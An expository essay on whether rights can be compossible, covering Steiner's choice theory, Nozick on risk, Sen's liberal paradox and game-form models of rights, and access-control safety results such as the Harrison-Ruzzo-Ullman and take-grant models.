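Steiner rejects the interest theory. On his "choice theory", the holder of a right is the person who can waive the corresponding duty or insist on it, whoever benefits. Palmer blames the interest theory for the conflicts, since rights defined by clashing interests will clash too. *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons* (Preda, 2024) argues that interest-based rights are best seen as goals, which may or may not give other people specific duties. If she is right, the conflicts Waldron describes are between goals, and Steiner can still maintain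 that strict rights never conflict. Many of the rights people call human rights would then not be strict rights.

### What is left of ordinary rights

Dowding and van Hees claim that no system of rights "worth the name" is compossible. People usually claim rights to act-types, such as speaking freely or attending a religious service. Nobody can guarantee that everyone can perform such an act when and where they want. To rule out every clash, the right to post a letter would have to become something like a right to use a certain mailbox between 3:00 and 3:05 a.m., with other people assigned the other slots. Likewise, if a church can't hold all its members, some of them would have no right to attend on Sunday.

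They also criticize Steiner's account of freedom. He holds that a person is free to do something only if she controls its physical components or would control them if she tried, and that only one person at a time can be in this position. But if many people could reach a mailbox within the next two minutes, this account seems to imply that none of them is free to use it then, even if only one of them wants to. Schmidtz raises a similar problem. Steiner says that Boris Becker and John McEnroe could not both have been free to win Wimbledon in 1990. Schmidtz replies that each was free to concede a match between them, since nobody would have stopped him, although they could not both have conceded it.

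Steiner's theory of rights can survive without this account of freedom, because titles to things can be separate however one defines freedom. For example, if a post office owns a mailbox and lets the public use it, someone who finds a queue there has lost no right. Dowding and van Hees accept that the theory isn't strictly contradictory, but object that it leaves too little of what people ordinarily mean by a right. Palmer welcomes this result because he thinks vague rights to privacy and to information are bound to conflict, and that people can protect their privacy well enough through property rights. This part of the dispute is more about how much of the ordinary idea of a right a theory has to preserve than about logic.

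Dowding and van Hees propose that having a right should be a matter of degree. Suppose R is a type of act, $r_1, \dots, r_k$ are particular acts of that type, and $p(r_i)$ is the probability that nobody and nothing prevents act $r_i$ in a relevant way. The extent of a person's freedom to do R is then some function of these probabilities:

$$\Phi(R) = \Phi\big(p(r_1), \dots, p(r_k)\big)$$

The value lies between 0 and 1, and a person who formally holds the right also has it in practice if the value exceeds a threshold. If someone could protest in three places with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the function might take the highest, 0.9, or the average, 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, she has the right in practice only if the function takes the highest. Dowding and van Hees leave the choice of function open and say that the threshold should depend on how important the right is and how much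 it costs to protect.

This account fits the ordinary view that a voter stuck in traffic still has the right to vote. But it gives up the guarantee of non-interference, since two people can each have a right to use the mailbox and still get in each other's way, provided it doesn't happen too often.

### Compossible but harmful

Suppose Steiner's defenders can answer all these critics, and everyone holds separate titles. A factory owner burns coal on her land while her neighbour hangs out washing on his. Both succeed in doing what they chose, but the washing turns grey. Loud music can spoil an evening in the next garden without stopping anyone from sitting there. Blasting at a quarry can put a village in danger, though on most days it doesn't affect the village. None of this makes anyone's action impossible, so the rights are compossible, as with the two backups, but exercising them can still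 harm others.

A defender could reply that smoke is a trespass, because the neighbour has title to the air above his garden and the factory owner uses that air when she fills it with soot. Whether this reply works depends on where an action ends. If "burning coal" involves only the coal, the furnace and the ground under it, separate titles permit it, even though the smoke dirties the neighbour's washing. If it also involves every place the smoke reaches, separate titles forbid it, but they also forbid any lamp or conversation that someone can see or hear from the next plot. Steiner's test compares the physical components of actions, but it does not determine which of an action's effects count as components.

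The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) addressed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He pictured a person's rights as a boundary around an area of moral space, and asked whether others may cross it without consent if they pay compensation. Consent removes the problem whichever answer is right. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, notes that virtually all natural-rights theorists hold that people can authorise, by informed consent, what would otherwise violate their rights. The neighbour could therefore sell the factory owner permission to send smoke over his garden.

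Nozick saw difficulties with both rules. If anyone may cross a boundary and pay afterwards, people will fear, say, having their arms broken, and paying the victims doesn't compensate those who were afraid but escaped harm. The person who crosses also keeps the whole gain, although the victim could have bargained for a share of it in advance. But if every crossing requires prior consent, people have to find and negotiate with everyone they might affect. This can cost more than the action is worth, and it is impossible when they can't tell in advance whom an accident will hurt.

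Risk makes the problem harder, because a risky action may turn out not to cross any boundary. One might say that an action violates someone's rights when its expected harm, the probability p of the harm multiplied by its size h, reaches a threshold t:

$$p \cdot h \geq t$$

Nozick objected that in the natural-rights tradition even the theft of a penny violates the owner's rights. The theft is certain to cause harm, so p is 1, and forbidding it requires a threshold t of no more than a penny. But a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10,000 of damage also has an expected harm of one penny. A threshold low enough to forbid the theft therefore forbids that risk too, and probably many car journeys. Raising the threshold enough to permit the journeys would also permit the theft. Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way for that tradition to decide which probabilities are too high.

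Nozick's own solution is that a community may forbid some risky activities but must compensate people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. If others forbid a man with epilepsy to drive, for example, they owe him some of the cost of other transport. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) describes how he applied the same reasoning to people who want to enforce their rights privately. Their methods endanger others, so the dominant protection agency may stop them, provided it compensates them.

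Nozick acknowledged that a complete ban on pollution would exclude too much. He proposed permitting polluting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, including the cost of the pollution. This test requires someone to compare the value of different people's activities, and Steiner wanted rights to make such comparisons unnecessary. Warren argues more generally that Nozick implicitly replaced absolute natural rights with a restricted version of them.

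So a ban on every crossing would forbid nearly everything people do, while a rule that tolerates small crossings allows them to add up. Suppose 5,000 drivers pass a school each year, and each may impose a 1-in-10,000 risk of a serious accident there. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one accident in the year is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{5000} \approx 0.39$$

No driver exceeds the limit, but the school faces a 39 per cent chance of an accident. Keeping that chance below about 1 per cent would require a limit of 2 in a million for each driver, which is fifty times stricter. The limit would have to fall again whenever more drivers used the road.

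Some critics fear that respecting rights could lead to catastrophe. Steiner answers that people can waive their rights, and would have sufficient reason to do so if they regarded the outcome as a catastrophe. Schmidtz replies that the holders may not know what is about to happen, and that there may be no time to tell them. Even if the drivers know all the figures, any one of them may reasonably decline to give up her journey, because staying at home would lower the chance of an accident by only about 0.006 percentage points.

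## Rights as powers over outcomes: results from social choice theory

Steiner tied each right to a physical thing, so his theory had difficulty with smoke and risk, which spread beyond the thing itself. Social choice theory, which studies how to make a common decision from many people's preferences, starts from outcomes instead. An outcome describes everything that matters to anyone, such as who reads which book, and a right is some kind of power over which outcome comes about. Even very modest rights conflict if that power is a say in how society ranks the outcomes. If each person instead controls their own part of the outcome, there is an exact condition under which everyone can use their rights at once.

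### One book and two readers

The economist Amartya Sen published the best-known clash in 1970. There is a single copy of D. H. Lawrence's novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, usually called Prude and Lewd. Prude reads it (p), Lewd reads it (l), or nobody does (n). Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather suffer through it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy the book, but would enjoy even more the thought of Prude having to read it. Their rankings, from best to worst, are

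$$\text{Prude: } n \succ p \succ l \qquad\qquad \text{Lewd: } p \succ l \succ n$$

Suppose society wants to rank the three outcomes in a way that respects personal liberty. The only difference between n and p is whether Prude reads a book, so his preference should decide, and n ranks above p. The only difference between l and n is whether Lewd reads one, so l ranks above n. Society also accepts the Pareto principle, that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the preferred one ranks higher. Both readers prefer p to l. Together these judgements give

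$$p \succ l \succ n \succ p$$

which is a cycle. Whichever outcome society picks, its own principles rank another one higher.

Sen proved that the problem is general. Call a person decisive over a pair of outcomes if society must rank the pair as that person does. No rule that works for every possible set of preferences can satisfy the Pareto principle and also make at least two people decisive over one pair each. It doesn't help to give them pairs with no outcome in common. Let the first person be decisive over x and y, and the second over z and w, and let their rankings be

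$$\text{First: } w \succ x \succ y \succ z \qquad\qquad \text{Second: } y \succ z \succ w \succ x$$

The first person's right puts x above y, and the second's puts z above w. Both prefer y to z and w to x. If everyone else in the society shares those two preferences, the result is again a cycle, from x to y to z to w and back to x.

Two early critics, Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham, accepted the proof but denied that Sen had described liberalism. They saw no general presumption in favour of free choice once a choice affects other people's welfare, and Lewd's reading affects Prude's welfare. Sen (1971), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal: Reply*, answered that liberalism would then protect a person's freedom only as long as nobody objected. It would add nothing to the Pareto principle and would not cover minority rights or privacy. Sen is right that people usually appeal to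 liberty when someone wants to read a book or wear a dress and others think they shouldn't. His reply also explains why the paradox needs meddlesome preferences. If Prude cared only about his own reading and Lewd only about his, they would not both prefer p to l, and there would be no cycle.

### Two shirts

The philosopher Allan Gibbard found in 1974 that rights of this kind can clash even without the Pareto principle, which gives weight to what Prude thinks about Lewd's reading.

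Peleg (1998) uses Gibbard's example throughout *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*. Two people, here called Mia and Dan, each own a white shirt and a blue shirt and must wear one of them. Mia wants the shirts to match, while Dan wants them to differ. There are four outcomes, written with Mia's colour first: ww, wb, bw and bb. Each person is decisive between any two outcomes that differ only in that person's shirt.

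Mia prefers ww to bw, because in both cases Dan wears white and she wants to match him. Dan prefers bw to bb, Mia prefers bb to wb, and Dan prefers wb to ww. Each of these comparisons concerns only the shirt of the person making it, so society must accept all four:

$$ww \succ bw \succ bb \succ wb \succ ww$$

The cycle does not rely on unanimity, because the two people never agree about any pair in it. Each comparison Mia makes is about her own shirt, so she can't be accused of meddling. Her preference does depend on what Dan wears, but many ordinary choices about clothes, meals and where to live also depend on what other people choose.

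### Rights as things people can do

Nozick replied to Sen in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that people use their rights to fix certain features of the world, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. The rights themselves do not rank outcomes. If a man has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, society has nothing left to rank about where he lives. On this view, Prude declines to read, Lewd reads, and society makes no judgement about Lewd's reading.

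Several economists and philosophers turned this idea into a formal theory. James Buchanan objected that nobody has a right to a complete social state, only to some elements of it. *The Impossibility of a Paretian (Il)liberal* (2023) traces the controversy from the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1971 to a second debate in 1996, in which Buchanan and Dennis Mueller took part and Sen replied. Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 1981 that a right is a group's ability to restrict the final outcome to a certain set. Robert Sugden argued that liberty concerns what procedures allow each person to do, rather than whether preferences are satisfied.

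The usual model is now the game form, which lists the strategies open to each person and assigns one outcome to every combination of strategies, without mentioning anyone's preferences. In the shirt example, Mia and Dan may each choose white or blue, and the four combinations lead to the four outcomes. There is no cycle because the model doesn't include a social ranking of the outcomes. Mia has the right to choose the colour of her own shirt, but not to get ww instead of bw, since that also requires Dan to wear white.

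Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura argued in 1992 that Sen's approach can report a violation where there is none. Suppose Mia and Dan dress at home, neither knows what the other will wear, and both are cautious. Their full rankings are

$$\text{Mia: } ww \succ bb \succ bw \succ wb \qquad\qquad \text{Dan: } bw \succ wb \succ ww \succ bb$$

Mia picks blue because white risks wb, her worst outcome, while the worst she can get with blue is bw. Dan picks white because blue risks bb, his worst outcome, while the worst he can get with white is ww. The result is bw, but Mia would have preferred ww, which differs only in her own shirt. By Sen's test, society has overridden her right, even though she chose the blue shirt herself and nobody interfered.

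Sen accepted that game forms describe many rights well, but he denied that this makes outcomes irrelevant. He argued that a doctor who treats an unconscious patient as she would have chosen respects her liberty, even though she cannot select a strategy. His other main argument was that outcomes matter when a society chooses which game form to adopt. People who claim a right not to have smoke blown in their faces care about the outcome, and whether a rule against smoking in offices is enough depends on how much smoke still reaches them.

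According to *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets, 2009), most specialists have come to prefer game forms to the older framework, though some, including Sen, disagree. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a game form describes what people may do once the rules exist, while Sen's second argument concerns the choice of those rules. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2001) treat that choice as a separate stage, in which a society decides which rights to give individuals before anyone exercises them.

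### When all the rights fit together

A constitution may list people's powers without specifying how people are to use them. Social choice theorists have established precisely when some procedure gives everyone exactly those powers.

An effectivity function E lists the promised powers. For each group G, E(G) contains every set of outcomes that G can force the result into, whatever everyone else does. Mia can force the result into {ww, wb} by wearing white and into {bw, bb} by wearing blue. Gärdenfors's rights have the same form. *Constitutions, effectivity functions, and game forms* (Peleg and Peters, 2010) explains that he counted a set of outcomes as a group's right if the group is legally entitled to a final outcome in that set.

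By definition, every group can force the result into the set of all outcomes, since something has to happen. No group can force it into the empty set, and everyone acting together can bring about any outcome. The theorem adds two conditions. The first, monotonicity, is that a group that can force the result into B can also force it into any set that contains B.

$$\text{if } B \in E(G) \text{ and } B \subseteq C, \text{ then } C \in E(G)$$

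The second is superadditivity, which means that if one group can force B and another group with no members in common can force C, then together they can force an outcome that lies in both B and C.

$$\text{if } G \cap H = \varnothing,\ B \in E(G) \text{ and } C \in E(H), \text{ then } B \cap C \in E(G \cup H)$$

Because no group can force the empty set, superadditivity implies that B and C always have at least one outcome in common. So one group's power can never prevent another group from using its own.

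A game form with exactly the powers in E exists if and only if E is monotonic and superadditive. Hervé Moulin proved this in 1983 for a finite number of outcomes, and Peleg extended it to infinitely many.

One direction is easy to prove. Suppose groups G and H don't overlap, and a game form lets G force the outcome into B and H force it into C. Both groups can carry out their plans at once, and the outcome then lies in both sets. Monotonicity holds because an outcome in B is also in every set that contains B.

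The other direction requires someone to invent a procedure for any list that passes the two conditions. In Peleg's, each person submits a form with three entries:

1. a claim, which consists of a group she belongs to and a set that E allows the group to force
2. a whole number
3. a rule for picking one outcome from any set that isn't empty

A claim counts only if every member of the group has submitted the same one. Since each person names a single group, the groups with valid claims never overlap, and by superadditivity their sets share at least one outcome. The procedure then adds up all the numbers, divides by the number of people, and uses the remainder to select one person. That person's rule picks the outcome from those that satisfy every valid claim.

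Any group can thus force each set on its list by claiming it. Peleg also has to show that no group gains extra powers. Suppose a group G tries to force a set C that isn't on its list. Some people must be outside G, because everyone together can force anything. Suppose these outsiders make no claims. Whatever the members of G submit, their valid claims narrow the outcomes to some set B, which is on G's list by superadditivity. B cannot lie inside C, because then C would also be on the list by monotonicity. So B contains an outcome outside C, and an outsider can submit a number that wins the draw and then pick that outcome.

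The shirts pass both conditions. Mia can force {ww, wb} or {bw, bb}, and Dan can force {ww, bw} or {wb, bb}. Each of Mia's sets shares exactly one outcome with each of Dan's:

| | Dan wears white: {ww, bw} | Dan wears blue: {wb, bb} |
|---|---|---|
| Mia wears white: {ww, wb} | ww | wb |
| Mia wears blue: {bw, bb} | bw | bb |

Larger sets that contain these also overlap, and the two people together can bring about any of the four outcomes. Peleg's forms are unnecessary here because choosing shirts independently already gives each person the required powers.

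The order of choice matters, though. If Dan dresses after seeing Mia, he can wear whichever colour she doesn't, which forces the result into {wb, bw}, a set that isn't on his list. A procedure in which Dan goes second therefore gives him more than a right to choose his own shirt, and Peleg shows that it does not represent the original rights.

Now suppose Mia has a right that the shirts match and Dan has a right that they differ. She can force the outcome into {ww, bb}, and he can force it into {wb, bw}. These sets have no outcome in common, so superadditivity fails and no procedure can honour both rights. Mia and Dan want the same things as before, but each now has a right that depends on the other's shirt.

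Some familiar rights also fail the test if they are stated carelessly. Peleg mentions a taxi driver who may smoke when he is alone in the car but must stop if a passenger objects. If the driver had the power to bring about a smoky car and the passenger had the power to bring about a clear one, the two sets of outcomes would not overlap. The driver's right has to be "smoke unless a passenger objects", which gives him no power to force a smoky car by himself. Peleg considers such conflicts marginal and usually assumes they do not arise. This seems optimistic, since many legal rights lapse when someone else is present or objects.

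The theorem is more permissive than Steiner's demand for separate domains. *Representations of Political Power Structures by Strategically Stable Game Forms* (2017), a survey of the field, describes the kingmaker game, which it takes from Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler. The first of three players names one of the other two as king, and the king chooses any outcome. No player can force an outcome alone, since the kingmaker doesn't choose the outcome and neither of the others can be sure of being named king. But any two players can together force any outcome. No player has a domain of their own, yet the powers are consistent because any two pairs share a member, so superadditivity never requires combining their powers.

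Checking the conditions is practical for a short list. *On effectivity functions of game forms* (Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues, 2009) notes that a computer can test superadditivity in time that grows polynomially with the length of the list. The paper also gives a simpler construction than Moulin's or Peleg's. Its number of strategies per player grows in proportion to the list, whereas in the earlier constructions that number can grow doubly exponentially. But the list itself can be enormous, since ten people and ten outcomes already give about a million pairs of a group and a set of outcomes to consider.

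The result is most useful to someone who starts with promised powers and needs a procedure. A designer who starts with definite actions and knows the outcome of every combination already has a game form. Because every combination of strategies has an outcome by construction, the product condition for compossibility holds, and the designer can calculate the effectivity function.

### Consistent rights and an outcome nobody wants

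The theorem doesn't mention preferences, so it can't guarantee that anyone will like the result. Give Prude and Lewd a copy of the book each, so that both may read or not as they please. These rights have the same structure as the shirts. Suppose the readers rank the four outcomes as follows, with 4 for the best and 1 for the worst, and Prude's number first:

| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
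|---|---|---|
| Prude reads | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Prude does not read | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

Whatever the other does, Prude does better by not reading and Lewd does better by reading. So Lewd reads alone, although both would prefer that Prude read alone. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person has a best choice that doesn't depend on the other's, but those choices together produce a result that both consider worse than another available one.

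Gibbard met this problem when he tried to fix the rights in the shirt example. He considered limiting a person's rights to unconditional preferences, such as preferring a white shirt whatever the other person wears. Mia and Dan then lose their claims, and the cycle disappears. But Prude and Lewd both have unconditional preferences about their own reading, and their rights conflict with the Pareto principle.

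Game forms avoid a contradiction because they don't include the Pareto principle, but the two readers still end up with an outcome they both like less than another. If liking the outcome less is a harm, this is a joint harm, and it doesn't depend on an odd choice of procedure. Peleg derives a general result from work by Rajat Deb, Pattanaik and Laura Razzolini. A person can veto an outcome if she has a strategy that excludes it whatever others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which nobody gains by switching alone. Whenever two people can each veto the same outcome, then for some preferences the game has a Nash equilibrium whose outcome is worse for everyone than another. Prude and Lewd can each veto any of the four outcomes by doing the opposite of what it requires of them.

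The kingmaker game avoids this because no player has a veto. If all three players preferred some other outcome, the king would have chosen it. According to the 2017 survey, powers can be arranged so that an equilibrium always exists and is never worse for everyone than another outcome only if no two separate groups can veto the same outcome. This condition rules out even the right to choose one's own shirt, at least when every combination of shirts is a distinct outcome and people may have any preferences about them.

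Some consistent rights lead to no stable outcome. Mia wants their shirts to match and Dan wants them to differ, so whatever they are wearing, one of them will want to change. Peleg proves that every procedure that gives them exactly these rights lacks a stable outcome. Suppose play settles on matching shirts. Mia cannot force a match, so Dan must have some reply to her current strategy that produces a mismatch, and he would switch to it. If play settles on a mismatch, the same argument applies to Mia. Peleg doesn't consider this a paradox, because game theorists are used to such games and solve them by letting players randomise. The survey's condition for an equilibrium to exist under all preferences is that individual rights be "weak", meaning that each excludes only a few outcomes.

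Restricting how people use their rights can improve the results. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail (2021), in *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games*, add John Stuart Mill's principle that freedom does not extend to harming others. They pick one outcome as a reference point. The players then take turns, and each may stay at the current outcome, move to another by changing her own action, or pass. An outcome takes effect once two players decide to stay at it, and if the players only pass, the reference outcome remains. Under the no-harm principle, a player may not stay at an outcome that leaves someone else worse off than the reference.

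Suppose the reference point is the result of the prisoner's dilemma, where Lewd reads alone. Prude may not stay at "nobody reads", because that would make Lewd worse off, and Lewd may not stay at "both read", because that would make Prude worse off. The only other outcome is that Prude reads alone. Both prefer this to the reference point, and players who look ahead will reach it. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove that the result is Pareto efficient for any reference point, meaning that no other outcome would be better for someone and worse for nobody. They also prove that every efficient outcome results from some reference point.

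The proof assumes a sequential game in which everyone knows everyone's preferences and looks ahead, which is much more than a right to read one's own book. The result also depends heavily on the reference point. If it is "nobody reads", Prude's favourite outcome, then any reading harms him, because the model counts psychological harm. Lewd is then not allowed to read his own copy, and the outcome is efficient. This is the kind of liberalism Sen criticised in 1971, where a person is free only if nobody minds. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as harm or which reference point to use, and that the principle may then give them no guidance.

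### Giving up a right

Gibbard's solution keeps the Pareto principle and lets rights lapse. His example is about marriage. Angelina would most like to marry Edwin, but would rather marry a judge than stay single. The judge wants whatever Angelina wants. Edwin would like both himself and Angelina to stay single, but would rather marry her than see her marry the judge. Let e stand for her marrying Edwin, j for her marrying the judge and 0 for her staying single.

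$$\text{Angelina: } e \succ j \succ 0 \qquad\qquad \text{Edwin: } 0 \succ e \succ j$$

Edwin has a right not to marry, which ranks nobody marrying above Edwin marrying Angelina. Angelina and the judge have a right to marry each other, which ranks their marriage above nobody marrying. All three people prefer Edwin marrying Angelina to the judge marrying her, so the rankings form a cycle. Gibbard argues that Edwin won't want to insist on his right, because Angelina will then marry the judge, and Edwin likes that even less than marrying her himself.

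Roughly, a person's right to have x rather than y lapses if insisting on it would lead to something that she likes no better than y. To check this, one looks for an outcome $y_1$ that she finds no better than y, and for a chain that leads from $y_1$ down to x:

$$y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ x$$

in which every step follows either from unanimity or from someone else's right. For Edwin, x is 0, y is e and $y_1$ is j. Angelina and the judge's right ranks j above 0, and Edwin likes j less than e. So his right lapses, and he marries Angelina. Gibbard proved that rights with this exception never conflict with the Pareto principle. By the same test Prude's right lapses when there is only one copy of the book, because Lewd would otherwise read it. Lewd's right remains, since he has nothing to fear from using it, and Prude reads the book.

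In the marriage example, a game form gives the same result without a special rule. Peleg lists the powers: Angelina alone can ensure that she stays single, Edwin alone can ensure that he doesn't marry her, and the two together can marry. These powers are consistent. If Edwin understands the situation, he says yes, which exercises his right rather than giving it up. But with two copies of the book, Prude can't get what he wants by reading one, because Lewd can still read the other. Prude would need Lewd to promise not to.

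Sen doubted that rights should lapse by calculation. Under Gibbard's rule, Edwin can lose his right because of everyone's preferences, without choosing to give it up. *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) describes this kind of solution as a reformulation of liberalism. Sen wanted to reformulate the Pareto principle instead. He thought that the reasons behind a shared preference should sometimes deprive it of weight, and that people who respect others' rights may not want their own preferences about other people's private lives to count. For example, if Lewd respects Prude's rights, he may be amused by the idea of Prude reading the book and still not want society to act on his amusement.

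He gave a similar answer to those who suggested a contract in which Prude agrees to read the book and Lewd agrees not to. A person can prefer that outcome without wanting to bind anyone to it. The contract would also be hard to enforce, since somebody would have to check that Prude was reading and not just turning the pages, and that Lewd wasn't reading in secret. People who care about liberty have good reason to dislike that sort of supervision. This objection is strong for private conduct, such as what people read or do in their bedrooms, but weaker when the conduct is easy to observe and nobody minds being observed, as when two factories agree on how much to dump in a river.

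Gibbard's rule has a further weakness if people can misstate their preferences. Gardner (1980) proved in *The strategic inconsistency of Paretian liberalism* that rules satisfying Gibbard's condition and a strong form of the Pareto principle are strategically inconsistent, whether or not people can form coalitions. The outcome people reach when they report strategically may differ from the one the rule would have selected from honest reports, so someone applying the rule can't rely on people's stated preferences to work out whose rights have lapsed. The problem doesn't arise in the example with one copy of the book, because Lewd already gets his favourite outcome and no false statement by Prude could keep the book from being read.

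### Non-interference in social judgements

Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani asked whether society's ranking of outcomes could respect a principle of non-interference, which limits how the ranking may respond when one person's welfare changes. Suppose society ranks policy X above policy Y. Then Ann's welfare falls under both policies, or rises under both, while everyone else's stays the same. Under their principle, if Ann still prefers X, society should not switch to ranking Y above X, because the change affected only her and the switch would penalise her for it.

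Familiar ways of ranking policies, such as by total welfare or by the welfare of the worst-off person, violate this modest-sounding requirement.

| Rule and situation | Ann and Ben under X | Ann and Ben under Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total, at first | 8, 3 | 2, 8 | X, by 11 to 10 |
| Highest total, after Ann's loss | 4, 3 | 1, 8 | Y, by 9 to 7 |
| Worst-off first, at first | 2, 5 | 1, 9 | X, by 2 to 1 |
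| Worst-off first, after Ann's gain | 8, 5 | 7, 9 | Y, by 7 to 5 |

In both examples Ann prefers X before and after the change, and nothing has happened to Ben, yet society turns against her.

The worst-off rule does respect the principle when Ann suffers a loss. In the first example, it picks X both times, by 3 to 2 and then by 3 to 1. In *The Paradoxes of the Liberal Ethics of Non-interference*, Mariotti and Veneziani (2009) found that a version of the principle restricted to losses, together with some standard assumptions, leads to an egalitarian ranking of welfare. This result is unexpected because the principle was inspired by Mill's defence of individual liberty.

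A worse consequence of the unrestricted principle is dictatorship. In *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* (2013), Mariotti and Veneziani proved that if a ranking of welfare satisfies both this principle and a weak Pareto principle, society always follows one person's strict preferences. *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference* (2017) contains a similar result for every social decision rule that respects unanimity. A dictatorship satisfies the principle because, if Ann is the dictator, society keeps ranking X first as long as she prefers it, however Ben's welfare changes.

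This dictatorship exists only in the ranking. A game form does not rank outcomes for society, so Mia and Dan can still choose their own shirts without either becoming a dictator. The theorem matters to anyone who wants a measure of social welfare to treat each person's gains and losses as that person's own business. Mariotti and Veneziani show that restricted versions of the principle are compatible with standard welfare rankings, so applying it only to losses avoids the dictator. But it is hard to see why society should have a reason to turn against Ann when she gains if it has none when she loses.

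## Access control: what a table of permissions can promise

Mia's right to choose her own shirt stays the same whatever she and Dan do, but rights in a computer system can change as users create files, share them and withdraw access. A designer who has checked the current table of each subject's rights over each object therefore also needs to know which tables it can turn into.

### Whether a right can leak

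*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a protection system as a table of permissions and a finite list of commands that change it. Each command first checks that certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed series of steps, which can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. In one example, a program that creates a file becomes its owner and may let others read it. In another, a program may read a file indirectly, through a second program that has the right to read it.

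Together, these two examples show how a leak can happen. Suppose Sam, Joe and Kim are programs, and an administrator has given Kim the right to read indirectly through Joe so that Kim can check Joe's earlier work.

| Command | What it checks | Change in the table |
|---|---|---|
| Sam creates a file | Nothing | Sam owns the file |
| Sam lets Joe read it | Sam owns the file | Joe may read the file |
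| Kim reads it through Joe | Joe may read the file, and Kim may read through Joe | Kim may read the file while the command runs |

Every command followed the rules, but Kim obtained a right that Sam never meant to give. The third command deletes the right as soon as it finishes. Harrison and colleagues still count this as a leak, because a real program could copy the file in the meantime.

Harrison and colleagues call a starting table unsafe for a right if some sequence of commands ends with one that enters that right into a cell that did not contain it. Taken literally, this definition makes almost every useful system unsafe, because owners can share their files. They therefore recommend first deleting from the table any subjects who could pass the right on but can be trusted not to. In the example, Sam would delete himself from the table after the second command and ask whether the right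 to read could still spread. It could, because the third command doesn't involve him.

### Why no program can answer for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every protection system and every starting table, whether the table is safe. Their proof makes a protection system imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer in which a head moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time.

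Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps them in order. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The subject at the head's position also has a right over itself that represents the machine's current state. Every rule of the machine becomes a command. For example, the rule "in state q, on symbol X, write Y, move left and go into state p" becomes a command that applies to two subjects s and s′ if s owns s′ and s′ has the rights q and X over itself. The command replaces X with Y, deletes q, and gives s the right p over itself. When the head moves past the end of the used tape, a command creates a new subject.

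At most one command applies at any point, so the table simulates the machine step by step. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks if and only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can decide for every machine whether that will happen.

The proof relies on commands that make several changes at once and on an unlimited supply of new subjects. If no command can create anything, the question becomes decidable, but answering it probably still takes exponential time. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question remains undecidable in the monotonic case, where commands never remove anything.

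If every command makes only a single change, an algorithm can decide safety. Harrison and colleagues argued that the shortest sequence of commands that leaks a right would never need to delete anything, because commands can check only for the presence of rights, not their absence. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found that this assumption was faulty, because deleting a right and then entering it again counts as a leak under the definition, and they corrected the proof. The single-change case still has little practical use, because creating a file and recording its owner already takes two changes.

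A designer can still prove that a particular system is safe. The theorem shows that designers can very easily write rules that make safety undecidable, but Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, a thesis on secure programming, says that people often misread it as showing that safety is never decidable. Miller counts at least three protection systems for which others have proved that safety is decidable. The same applies to agents that create other agents and give them rights. If their designers allow arbitrary conditions on who may pass which rights to whom, there may be no way to check whether the system is safe, so they should choose rules that make this check possible.

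### Take and grant

The best-known example of such a choice is the take-grant model. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that protection rules that look simple on their own can interact in extremely complex ways. According to Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, researchers developed the model in response to the undecidability result. They fixed one small set of rules and asked what it allows.

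The model draws an arrow from x to y and labels it with x's rights over y. There are two special rights, take and grant, besides ordinary ones such as read. Subjects can change the graph in four ways:

- take: if x has the take right over y, x may acquire any right that y has
- grant: if x has the grant right over y, x may give y any right that x has
- create: x may create a new subject or object, with any rights over it
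- remove: x may delete its own rights over something

A program that can grant rights to another program can also gain rights from it, if the other program cooperates. Suppose a manager program may grant rights to a worker program, and the worker can read a file that the manager can't. In a sequence from Snyder's paper, the manager creates a folder over which it has both the take and grant rights, and grants the worker the grant right over that folder. The worker then grants the folder the right to read the file, and the manager takes this right from the folder.

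So the direction of an arrow between two subjects doesn't matter if both cooperate. In *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model*, Bishop calls a group of subjects linked by take or grant rights, in either direction, an island. Every member of an island can obtain any right that another member has. If the graph contains only subjects, a subject can acquire a right only if someone on its island has it. Passive objects complicate the conditions, but a program can still check them in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of new objects.

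The model is therefore tractable, but its results are often unwelcome. If a coordinator can grant rights to each of ten workers, all eleven programs are on one island. A separate permission list for each worker determines what it can do at the start, but doesn't limit the rights it can obtain from cooperating programs.

Snyder also studied theft, where a subject acquires a right without anyone who held it at the start granting it to anyone. Roughly, this is possible if the thief can obtain the take right over someone who has that right. An owner can accidentally help by granting some other right. Snyder showed how to calculate the smallest number of subjects who must act for a right to move. A leak that needs the help of a dozen people with different employers may be unlikely, but it is more likely if the dozen subjects are copies of one program, because an input that gets one copy to help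 may work on the others.

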